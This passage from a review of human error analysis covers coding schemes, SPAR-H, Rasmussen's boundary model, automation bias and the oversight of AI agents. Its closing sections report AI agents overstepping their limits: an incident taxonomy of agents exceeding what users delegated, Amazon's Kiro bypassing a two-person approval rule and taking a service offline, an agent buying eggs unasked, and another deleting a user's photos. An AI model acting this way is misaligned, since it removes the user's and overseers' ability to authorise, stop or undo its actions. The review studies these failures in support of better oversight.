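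A plant can also replace an unreliable coding scheme. Wallace, Ross and Davies (2002), in *The Creation of a New Minor Event Coding Scheme*, tested the system that a hazardous British industry used for minor events and found that its causal codes did not meet normal standards of reliability. They built new codes from a model of how people in that industry worked, which were much more reliable in a second trial. Broad categories also help analysts agree. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.92 for individual judgements about 430 surgical deaths, such as whether leadership or communication had failed. However, a category as broad as "communication" is less useful to a hospital deciding what to change.

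Coders who agree can still share a mistake, so Goode and colleagues also compared the practitioners' codes with those of the scheme's creators. The two matched in about 74 per cent of cases on the 14 broad codes and 68 to 71 per cent on the fine ones. This comparison tests whether practitioners use the scheme as its creators intended, but not whether the creators were right about the accident.

### Counting errors and opportunities

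Suppose that coders do agree and a plant knows how many errors of each kind its staff reported. A risk analyst needs a *human error probability*:

human error probability = number of errors of a given kind / number of opportunities to make them.

Event reports supply at most the numerator of this fraction. Rasmussen and colleagues wanted analysts to obtain what they called "denominator" information by studying the task. This is manageable for scheduled work. If technicians test a safety system 2,000 times a year and forget to reopen the valves four times, the probability of forgetting is 0.002 per test.

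An opportunity for misdiagnosis is much harder to define. Suppose operators misjudge the state of a plant three times in a year with 30 disturbances and 3,000 alarms. Counting each disturbance as an opportunity gives a probability of 0.1, and counting each alarm gives 0.001. Either may be reasonable, but an analyst who applies the per-alarm figure to a disturbance will underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

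Unreported corrections distort the numerator as well. Suppose operators perform 10,000 acts and make 100 errors. They correct 90 at once, and the plant files reports on the other ten. The error rate calculated from the reports is 10 / 10,000, or 0.1 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

Estimates go wrong when an analyst mistakes the reported rate, which covers only uncorrected errors, for the rate of slips. In Swain's method, the right calculation multiplies the chance of a slip (1 per cent) by the chance of missing it (10 per cent) to give 0.1 per cent. An analyst who starts from the reported 0.1 per cent and multiplies by 10 per cent again counts the same corrections twice and gets 0.01 per cent. Using the reported rate for a control whose effects nobody can undo also underestimates the error rate tenfold.

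A training simulator avoids much of this difficulty because an observer can count every attempt, including the slips that operators correct. The NRC designed a data collection scheme that uses simulator studies alongside event reports. But simulator time is expensive, and crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may be more alert than they would be during a normal shift.

### SPAR-H and its multipliers

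Since few tasks have usable counts, analysts usually calculate a probability from a general base rate. In SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), the analyst chooses a base rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it, or 0.001 for carrying out an action. Boring and Blackman described the method as easy to use and widespread among industry and regulators.

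The analyst then rates eight shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. Normal conditions count as 1, worse ones as more than 1, and some favourable ones as less than 1. The formula is

human error probability = base rate × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8.

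Suppose a crew has to diagnose a stuck relief valve, as at Three Mile Island. The analyst rates stress as high, which has a multiplier of 2, and the situation as moderately complex, also 2. If everything else is normal, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

Now suppose the analyst also knows that the valve's indicator light can be misleading. Missing or misleading instruments have a multiplier of 50, so the product becomes 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which *b* is the base rate and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

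probability = *bM* / (*b*(*M* − 1) + 1).

In this case the result is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability, which keeps the answer below 1. The analyst then adds the chance of a slip in carrying out the response. High stress doubles that chance from 0.001 to 0.002, which hardly changes the total.

The answer depends heavily on a single judgement about the panel.

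| Rating of the instruments | Multiplier | Product of all multipliers | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 200 | 0.67 |

Analysts who disagree about the classification will therefore also estimate different error rates. If one rates a panel as normal and another rates it as misleading, their estimates will differ by a factor of about 17. The ratings also depend on hindsight. Before the accident, an analyst who believed that the light showed the valve's actual position would have had no reason to choose the last row. Step-by-step guidance from the NRC can make the ratings more uniform, but analysts can only rate flaws they know about.

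Most of the multipliers can be traced to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, whose figures were largely extrapolation and expert judgement. SPAR-H makes those judgements explicit and easy to repeat, but they are still not measurements. It also only partly answers Rasmussen's objection that no multiplier can convert the failure rate of a reflex into that of reasoning. Diagnosis has its own base rate, ten times that for action, but the analyst still uses multipliers to adjust the rate for an ordinary diagnosis to one made in an unforeseen emergency.

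### Predictions against simulator crews

The NRC and research institutes in several countries tested predictions of this kind in the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study. Teams of analysts applied different methods to simulated nuclear accidents, and the organisers compared their predictions with what real operating crews did in a simulator in Halden, Norway. The predicted probabilities for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. The teams also disagreed about what would make an action difficult.

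Such a spread could come from the methods or from the people using them. In a follow-up study in the United States, Forester, Liao and colleagues helped separate the two by having more than one team apply the same method. Teams using the same method still arrived at different probabilities, partly because they differed in how thoroughly they had worked out what the crew would see and do before choosing any ratings. The same weakness appeared in the coding studies, where people agreed more on causes they were given than on causes they had to find.

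Simulator studies are better at testing how analysts rank tasks by likelihood of error than at testing the probabilities they predict. If analysts expect one task to be much harder than another, a modest number of crews may show whether they were right. But if 15 crews attempt an action and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing at the same level that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

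### Newer methods and AI tools

NRC staff have since developed a method in which analysts look more closely at the mental steps in a task. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) set out the general approach in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) adapts it for assessing particular events and plant conditions. The analyst considers separately whether people could fail to detect information, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. These activities resemble the steps on the Risø chart.

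The method also treats lack of time separately from errors of thought and action. If the crew has a 5 per cent chance of running out of time and a 2 per cent chance of failing for another reason, the overall probability of failure is

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 0.069, or about 7 per cent.

An engineer can see from the two parts whether the plant would gain more from a faster procedure or a clearer display. In SPAR-H, time is one of eight multipliers, and its effect is harder to isolate in the product. However, the newer method requires more judgements from the analyst, and two analysts can differ on each additional one.

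AI tools could help analysts both classify errors and count them. Mandelli and Wang, of Idaho National Laboratory, proposed a framework for automating the search for root causes in nuclear plants, partly because manual analysis is slow and inconsistent. Their system combines plant measurements, maintenance records and system documentation. It then compares possible causes by whether the plant's layout allows them, whether the timing fits and whether similar events have happened before. These checks are better suited to explaining a pump failure than an operator's wrong diagnosis, because measurements and maintenance records contain little about what the operator believed.

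A language model coding human error could apply one reading of the categories to every report, which would remove the differences between coders that Cotter and Yesilbas found. It might still make the same mistake each time, such as recording every interrupted act as a lapse of memory. A constant bias distorts comparisons between plants less than a different bias at each plant, provided that the plants write their reports in similar ways. The fair test would be to compare the model's codes with those of investigators who had interviewed the people involved. Comparing them with codes other people assigned from the same thin reports would show only whether the model's codes matched their guesses.

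Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, concluded that combining AI with models of human thinking markedly improves the prediction of error. They also named scarce data, opaque algorithms and continued reliance on expert judgement as obstacles. Some of the tools they reviewed watch for errors and signs of fatigue or overload while people work. Such monitoring could supply counts that event reports lack, both of corrected slips and of opportunities for error. For example, a digital control system can log every valve command, including a wrong one that the operator reverses two seconds later. Software could detect and count these reversals, but it would still need information about what the operator intended, since people also reverse commands when they change their minds.

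## Whether accidents should be explained by human error at all

By the 1990s Rasmussen doubted that error statistics could explain accidents, even if more reliable coding and better counts improved them. Rasmussen (1999) wrote that research programmes had tried to sort fragments of human behaviour into errors "without any significant success". His own group's 1981 scheme was one of these attempts.

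### Why Rasmussen turned to normal work

Rasmussen's doubts about explaining accidents by human error grew out of his own theory. In 1997 he described the 1981 scheme as an attempt to explain malfunctions by psychological mechanisms that normally succeed. The habit that may have led an operator to switch off the wrong pumps during a telephone call had probably served well on many earlier calls. If the same mechanism produces both success and failure, a researcher who studies only the failures will learn little about how it works. In a 1985 passage quoted by Woods and colleagues, Rasmussen concluded that the scientific basis for judging human reliability would be the study of normal behaviour in real work, rather than of error as a separate topic. By 1990 he held that errors do not form a separate class of behaviour that anyone could study.

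People also learn by exploring limits. A crane driver learns how fast to swing a load by going slightly too fast, seeing the load sway and slowing down. Nobody records an error if the driver can see and undo the effect, but otherwise the same attempt can become what Rasmussen called an "unsuccessful experiment with unacceptable consequences". A company that prevented all such experiments would also keep its drivers from learning where the limit is.

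Rasmussen distrusted written instructions as a standard for judging behaviour. The people who write them usually consider one task at a time, whereas staff must fit several together. Staff therefore rarely follow instructions to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. After an accident, an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice. But if colleagues had broken the same rule on other days without an accident, the breach does not explain why one happened that day.

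Rasmussen saw his change of mind as part of a wider movement. Economists had worked out how a rational person should decide, psychologists had then catalogued people's departures from this ideal, and later researchers studied how experienced people actually decide at work. He thought safety research was following the same course, from prescribing correct procedures to classifying errors and then to modelling the conditions that shape behaviour. He placed his own group's taxonomy in the middle stage, which he thought researchers were leaving behind.

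He still considered Swain's methods of error analysis adequate for routine work such as maintaining a plant's safety systems.

### The boundary model

In 1997 Rasmussen proposed a model of how a whole organisation can become unsafe without anybody making an unusual error. In the model, three boundaries separate the workable ways of doing a job from those that would make the company fail economically, demand more work than staff will accept, or be unsafe. Instructions leave staff free to choose among many of these workable ways.

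Local conditions change from day to day, so people keep trying small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The variations would have no overall direction on their own, but two steady pressures give them one. Managers want lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the limit of acceptable workload. Together these pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

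Suppose a check before departure takes at least 4 minutes to do properly. Crews spend 10 minutes on it on average, and any one check may be up to 2 minutes longer or shorter, so the quickest takes 8. If crews cut the average by 1 minute a year, every check is still long enough after four years. In the fifth year the average falls to 5 minutes and the quickest checks take only 3, so crews miss a fault in some of them, although no one made a large or sudden change at any point.

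Safety campaigns counter the pressures to reduce cost and effort, and can keep the work at some distance from the boundary. Rasmussen warned that a campaign works only while it continues, because those pressures never stop. A wider safety margin does not always help either. He cited studies of anti-lock car brakes and of new bicycle paths in Copenhagen as evidence that people often adapt to a safety measure in ways that offset its benefit. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in working near it.

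The boundary is especially hard to see in a system with several safeguards. Someone who weakens one safeguard notices no effect as long as the others work. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on what people in other departments have already done.

Rasmussen illustrated this with the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge. His diagram of the accident has two branches, one leading to a less stable ship and the other to an unsafe docking procedure.

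| Who decided | Decision or practice | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and shipyard | Stability analysis, weight of added equipment | Stability |
| Lorry companies | Routinely excessive loads | Stability |
| Passenger managers | Too many passengers | Stability |
| Harbour designers | Layout of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge | Docking |
| Operations managers | Transfer of the ship to Zeebrugge, standing orders, time pressure | Docking |
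| Captain and crew | Planning, working patterns, unsafe rules of thumb | Docking |

According to Rasmussen, the decision makers in the shipping company were each trying to be cost-effective in their own department, and none was likely to see the whole pattern. A single act could then trigger the accident. He argued that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

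A shared pressure makes such coincidences much more likely. Suppose that a company has four safeguards, each out of action on one day in ten. If they fail independently, all four are out of action together on one day in 10,000. Now suppose that the company spends a tenth of its time under severe pressure, and that each safeguard is then out of action on half of the days. Even if the safeguards fail independently within those periods, all four are out of action together on

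0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.006 of all days,

or about one day in 160. The average for each safeguard can still be one day in ten, so an inspector who looked at them separately would see no difference.

The evidence for the model is less convincing than the reasoning behind it. Rasmussen cited court reports on Zeebrugge, the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, and Chernobyl as showing that organisations had migrated towards an accident under competitive pressure to cut costs. Because he included only accidents, and no companies that faced the same pressure without one, the cases cannot show how often migration ends in disaster. Chernobyl also fits the description badly, because the Soviet state ran the plant and it had no commercial competitors. The model also provides no way to measure distance from the boundary, so a regulator who accepts it still needs another way to judge how close a particular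 ferry company has come.

### When the error label ends the inquiry

Woods, Cook and Dekker reached a similar position by considering what people do once they have called something a human error. They argue that calling an act an error marks it as wrong without explaining why it seemed right at the time, and that people who accept the label as the cause tend to stop looking. According to Woods and Cook, people usually respond by removing those involved, retraining others, urging everyone to try harder, and adding procedures and automation. These responses leave in place much of what shaped the act, so the next person may make the same error. Woods, Cook and Dekker therefore conclude that investigators should treat an error as a symptom and start their inquiry there. Safety researchers often call the account that blames a person the "first story" and the account of the surrounding system the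 "second story".

Dekker called the thinking behind the first story the "old view". On this view, systems are basically safe and human error causes accidents, so it makes sense to protect the system from people. Dekker doubted that error is a separate category of performance.

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) recounts a wartime case that supports the second story. The American B-17 bomber had an unusual number of crash landings. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the controls for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and close together, and that pilots busy with a landing were raising the wheels instead of the flaps. He fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and the error almost disappeared. An investigator who had stopped at "pilot error" would have had no reason to examine the controls.

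The case is much less useful as an argument against classifying errors, because somebody had to group the crashes by type of act before anyone could see that many pilots had made the same wrong movement.

An investigator who looks for the second story behind an operator's error also has to stop searching for causes at some point. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable about an operator who enters the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some enlightened people blame the organisation instead. The designers reply that they followed the rules of their profession, and others mention deadlines, budgets and the benefit of hindsight. They also ask whether the proposed changes would be worth the expense, and the enlightened people hesitate to answer. An investigator who moves the blame from the operator to the manager has only chosen a different stop rule. To explain the manager's decision,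 the investigator would have to reconstruct what the manager knew and wanted, just as for the operator.

### Success and failure from the same adjustments

Hollnagel argued that no plan covers every situation, so people constantly adjust what they do, for instance by trading thoroughness for speed. These adjustments usually produce good results, and organisations depend on them. Occasionally they combine with bad results, and people call one of them an error. Hollnagel concluded that safety specialists should study how work normally succeeds, an approach he called Safety-II. He called the older aim of preventing failures Safety-I, and presented the two as complementary.

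Accident reports leave out how often people make the same errors without an accident. Suppose that ferry crews skip a check before 90 of every 100 departures, and that they skipped it before nine of the last ten accidents. Crews skip it just as often before safe departures, so the figures give no sign that skipping it makes an accident more likely. An analyst who reads only the accident reports will take the skipped check for the main cause, and can discover the mistake only by observing ordinary departures.

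The same kind of comparison can also count against an adjustment. Suppose skipping a different check raises the chance of an accident from one in a million departures to one in 10,000. Crews who skip it will still arrive safely 99.99 per cent of the time, so the short cut will look efficient even though it makes each trip a hundred times as dangerous. This is consistent with Hollnagel's premises, because success and failure can come from the same kind of adjustment even though some adjustments are far riskier than others. A company needs to know which ones are riskier.

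### Why investigators still need categories

An investigator can describe one accident as a story, but a company that receives 500 reports a year has to find out which of them describe the same problem. Woods and colleagues themselves used a category, mode error, when they discussed an airliner crash at Strasbourg in which the pilots had apparently mistaken the mode of the cockpit automation. After the crash, people in the industry pointed to earlier flights on which crews had made similar errors. On at least one of these, a ground proximity alarm had alerted the crew in time to an unexpected descent. To recognise those flights as precursors of the crash, people needed some shared idea of what the events had in common.

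Several of the critics' objections also do not apply to the 1981 scheme. Woods and colleagues complained that formal reporting systems typically record only the surface of an error, such as a confusion between two switches. The 1981 scheme also records the mechanism behind the error, and has the analyst look for outside causes before considering spontaneous human variability. Because it has an entry for harmful coincidences between normal activities, an analyst could use it for an accident in which nobody did anything unusual.

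However, the scheme can miss gradual migration, because it defines a cause as an event or a change from normal working conditions. If crews shorten a check by a minute a year, each shorter check becomes normal practice, so there is no change to identify on any single day. The analyst could record the hurried checks as a general condition, but only after noticing that normal practice had become unsafe.

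Researchers designed systems methods partly to find such problems. These methods analyse the whole organisation and its surroundings instead of starting from one person's act. In Nancy Leveson's STAMP, an analyst looks for inadequate control over a hazard at each level of an organisation. In Hollnagel's FRAM, the analyst traces how ordinary variations in several activities combine.

Rasmussen used his own method, AcciMap, to map an accident in which a lorry carrying dangerous goods ran off the road in snow and its ruptured tank spilled oil into a drinking-water reservoir. The map begins with the road, the weather and a roadside boulder. It continues through the lorry's speed and the company's transport schedules to road maintenance budgets, safety regulations and national transport policy. Leplat and Rasmussen's earlier analysis of the lorry with faulty brakes went no further than the companies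 that ran and built that lorry.

Evidence becomes harder to find at each higher level. Read and colleagues acknowledge that decisions made long before an accident may be poorly documented, and that in-depth investigations cost more than simple ones. Rasmussen wanted analysts who knew the work thoroughly at every level, from the equipment to the law, but few investigation teams are likely to have that knowledge. If a systems analysis took 40 hours and a coding form took half an hour, a plant with 500 reports a year would need 20,000 hours to analyze them all and 250 hours to code them. The plant could reserve systems analysis for serious events, but it would still need some way to sort the rest.

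Systems methods also have a consistency problem. To compare two AcciMaps, an analyst must decide whether a factor in one is the same as a factor in the other. Goode and colleagues built their coding scheme to help with this, but the practitioners who tested it often disagreed about the detailed codes. Ergai's coders also often disagreed about HFACS categories, and the two tests differed too much to show which approach is more reliable.

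### Where the profession stands

Read and colleagues describe three camps among human factors specialists. The first uses the term "human error" in good faith, to learn from errors. The second uses it for convenience with outsiders but looks for organisational causes. The third has abandoned the term as unclear and harmful. Read and colleagues predict that the third camp will grow, but do not say how large it is now. Error methods were still prominent in academic writing at the time. By the end of 2020, the main source for CREAM had 1,149 citations and the main source for HFACS had 252, although citations are a poor guide to what investigators use.

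The review recommends that investigators stop treating human error as a cause of accidents. It suggests replacing "error" and "violation" with neutral words such as "action" and "decision". But it also recommends keeping methods for predicting errors during equipment design. Two of the systems methods it favours draw on the older tradition. Net-HARMS builds on an established technique for predicting errors, and cognitive work analysis uses Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. The reform would therefore keep much of the classification while rejecting the claim that the error explains the accident.

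On these points the two sides differ mostly in emphasis. Few people on either side deny that the habits that produce errors usually work well, that working conditions shape behaviour, or that an inquiry should go beyond the operator. They disagree about whether the word "error" does more good than harm, which may depend on who hears it. Read and colleagues cite research in which media reports that blamed an individual made people more likely to agree that the individual deserved punishment. They also accept that calling an act an error, instead of a deliberate violation, can protect someone from unjust blame.

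Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test Rasmussen's claim that cost pressure moves ordinary companies towards the safety boundary. They could measure how long crews spend on safety checks over several years, in companies with and without accidents, and see whether that time falls faster where cost pressure is greater.

Whether systems methods prevent more accidents than error taxonomies do is also a factual question. Read and colleagues argue that the traditional approach has reached its limits, noting that accident rates in aviation, road and rail transport have stopped falling in many richer countries. That is consistent with their argument, but rates would also level off if companies had already adopted the cheapest remedies, whichever method had suggested them.

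A direct test of whether error taxonomies or systems methods prevent more accidents would be slow. Suppose that 50 plants use an error taxonomy and have one serious accident a year between them, while 50 similar plants use a systems method that halves the rate. After 20 years, the expected totals would be 20 accidents and 10, a difference still too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. Researchers would probably have to compare minor incidents instead, and they would need categories to count them.

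## Errors of people who supervise automated systems

Rasmussen's categories suit people who act on a plant directly, for example by opening a valve or repairing a pump. People who supervise an automatic system may touch nothing for hours. They mostly err by not noticing that the machine has gone wrong or by taking over too late. They can also err by stopping a machine that was working properly.

### Bainbridge's ironies

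In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate a process because they consider operators unreliable still leave operators every task the designers could not automate. Removing the easy parts of a job also makes the hard parts harder, because people lose the practice the easy parts gave them.

Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore control it like a beginner when something goes wrong and they have to take over.

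Suppose a plant's five crews deal with 100 disturbances a year by hand, or 20 per crew. If automation then handles 98 of them, each crew deals with a disturbance only once every two and a half years on average. The remaining disturbances are also likely to be the most unusual, since the designers did not foresee them.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators also came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over from an automated system within seconds cannot prepare this way.

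Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

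Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift and practice on simulators. She also wanted machines to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the human factors profession, which tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability. The paper argues that few of the profession's usual solutions would work without that variability.

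### Relying on a machine too much or too little

*Over-reliance* means wrongly accepting a machine's output or wrongly leaving it in control. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct output or taking over from a machine that would have done better. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control. Switching to manual looks like under-reliance, but it may also have kept the operators in practice in case the automation failed.

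*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, without adequate checking. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid when it is wrong, either ignoring contrary information or not looking for any. Swain and Guttmann earlier used the same two terms for steps that people leave out or do incorrectly, so error counts based on the two sets of definitions are not comparable.

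Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design in detail. Eighty students at a simulated flight display used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and other instruments never were.

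Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average results per person.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
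| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88. In a real cockpit, it might do far more harm, because an aid is most likely to fail in situations its designers did not foresee.

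Excessive confidence in the aid does not explain the students' errors. They underestimated how reliably it signalled events, putting the figure at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent, yet they followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

Students in the unaided group responded correctly to only 82 per cent of the 88 ordinary events but missed just 3 per cent of the six critical ones, although nothing marked those six as special for them. Skitka counted any response to a critical event as noticing it, even an incorrect one, which may explain part of the gap. The six events may also have been easier to see than most, but both groups faced the same six, so this does not explain the large difference between the groups.

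### Checking the output of AI systems

People who review AI output face a similar trade-off, and the more accurate the system is, the less they can improve its results. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer catches three of its five errors. The reviewer will also overturn some correct answers, and if there are more than three of these, the review makes the results worse. If the system is right in 99 cases and the reviewer catches errors at the same rate, the review makes the results worse when the reviewer overturns more than about one correct answer in 165.

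*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues, on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing performance, as evidence that human reviewers miss wrong outputs and can add errors of their own. It also cites a 2025 study of endoscopists at several centres as evidence that working with AI can erode expertise, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. That study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the result.

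Gaube and colleagues concluded that having a system explain its answers does not guarantee that people will understand it or intervene reliably. They cited a 2024 experiment on selecting job applicants in which explanations did not reduce the harm done by wrong advice.

A reviewer also needs evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with some independence. A language model read the full record of each run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In the other 28 per cent, a supervisor would have needed knowledge from outside the record. Where the record did contain evidence, no agent acted on it in 88 per cent of cases. Half of the faults arose within the first 18 per cent of the run, so a human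 supervisor would often have had time to step in. But no people supervised these runs, and a clue that a model finds afterwards may be hard for a person to spot among hundreds of messages.

### Classifying what the machine did

To explain a supervisor's error, an investigator also has to describe the machine's failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which Skraaning and Jamieson first published online in 2023, argues that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly to predict well how people will respond to it. After reviewing three aviation events, they proposed three categories:

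- *Elementary failures*, in which a single component or function stops working, for example because it loses power.
- *Systemic failures*, in which equipment, logic and functions combine to produce a bad result.
- *Breakdowns in human-automation interaction*, for example when a machine enters a mode that the operator cannot recognise.

They put slips and misunderstandings by people and organisations in a separate group, which would include a pilot accidentally switching off an automatic function.

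Other researchers questioned where to draw the boundary of the system. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place each failure within a system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure as that boundary expands. If an airline cuts training and a pilot then misreads a mode, an investigator could attribute the failure to the display, the pilot or the airline, again depending on the stop rule.

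van Paassen and colleagues replied to Skraaning and Jamieson in 2024 with a classification by mechanism instead of visible symptoms. They used Rasmussen's three levels to describe the machine as well as the person. An autopilot that continuously adjusts its controls resembles skill-based behaviour, and a system that acts when certain conditions hold resembles rule-based behaviour. They counted automation as having failed if it prevented people from achieving their goals, even if every part worked as built.

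| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic failure | A sensor, motor, data link or power supply fails | Electronics on a Qantas flight in 2008 sent data with the wrong label, though a flaw in the design let the error through |
| Design-induced failure | The machine works as built, but its designers misjudged the situation or the user's goal | When a Boeing 737 MAX lost a door plug and cabin pressure, the cockpit door opened automatically and blocked a lavatory door |
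| Coordination failure | The person cannot see, understand or control what the machine is doing | A car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and the driver has no quick way to override it |
| Systemic failure | Several automatic functions interfere with one another or compete for attention | Near Amsterdam in 2009, one system reduced an airliner's engine power while another held its flight path, and it stalled |

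Their analysis of MCAS, the system that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX, shows why the level of behaviour matters. MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were in and a sensor reported too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow. On the two flights that crashed, the sensor gave a false reading from the start. A person who saw both that reading and the aircraft accelerating and climbing normally would have concluded that the sensor was broken. MCAS could not reason this way, and the pilots, who could, had no instrument that showed the reading.

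The four classes overlap. The MCAS accidents, for example, involved a faulty sensor, a design that did not allow for it, poor information for the pilots and many alarms at once. Coordination and systemic failures do not correspond to any one of Rasmussen's levels. In 2024 van Paassen and colleagues saw no need for a knowledge-based class, because they thought automation did not yet reason about its surroundings and goals. AI agents now make and revise plans, so supervisors may also face bad decisions that result from a machine's reasoning.

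### Failures between people and AI agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a taxonomy from 695 incidents in two public databases. In each incident, a deployed agent had failed or had harmed someone who used or encountered it. The paper classes autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent made decisions and acted on them between points of human involvement. An incident can appear in several rows of the table.

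| Stage | Failure | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | The agent's role is unclear | 88 | 25 |
| | The source of information is unclear | 224 | 40 |
| | The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
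| | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control fails | 42 | 17 |
| | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | Permission for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
| | The user becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |

People lacked time to intervene in 22 per cent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents but in only about 1 per cent of the 453 low-autonomy ones. These figures come from publicly reported cases, so they do not measure rates in everyday use. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so some of the difference may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists report.

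Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and reached kappas between 0.74 and 0.93, far higher than those in the air traffic control study. However, they had developed the definitions themselves over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so people new to the scheme would probably agree less.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues defined their categories by observable evidence rather than inferred mental states, so their scheme resembles Rasmussen's external modes without the mechanisms. When an error goes undetected, the user may have ignored a clear warning, or the screen may have shown nothing unusual. An investigator has to separate these cases, because only the first could be automation bias.

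They concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the model. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, it would have returned a list.

Requiring human approval does not always stop an automated system from acting without it. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

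### What a supervisor needs

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube and colleagues examined what makes such oversight effective, using discussions at a 2025 research seminar. They defined oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. Some overseers correct single outputs in real time, some look for patterns and redesign the system, and others enforce laws and contracts.

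The framework has three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The examples below, which come from several sources, illustrate how each can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The right information is available | A user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop, could not see which files it was removing, and lost about 15 years of family photographs |
| The overseer notices the information | Skitka's students missed gauge readings that the aid did not announce |
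| The overseer interprets it correctly | The Three Mile Island crew took a rising water level to mean too much water |
| The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Kiro's inherited access removed the second person's chance to refuse the change |
| An intervention is feasible in the situation | A user could not stop an agent from her phone and lost more than 200 e-mails before she reached her computer |

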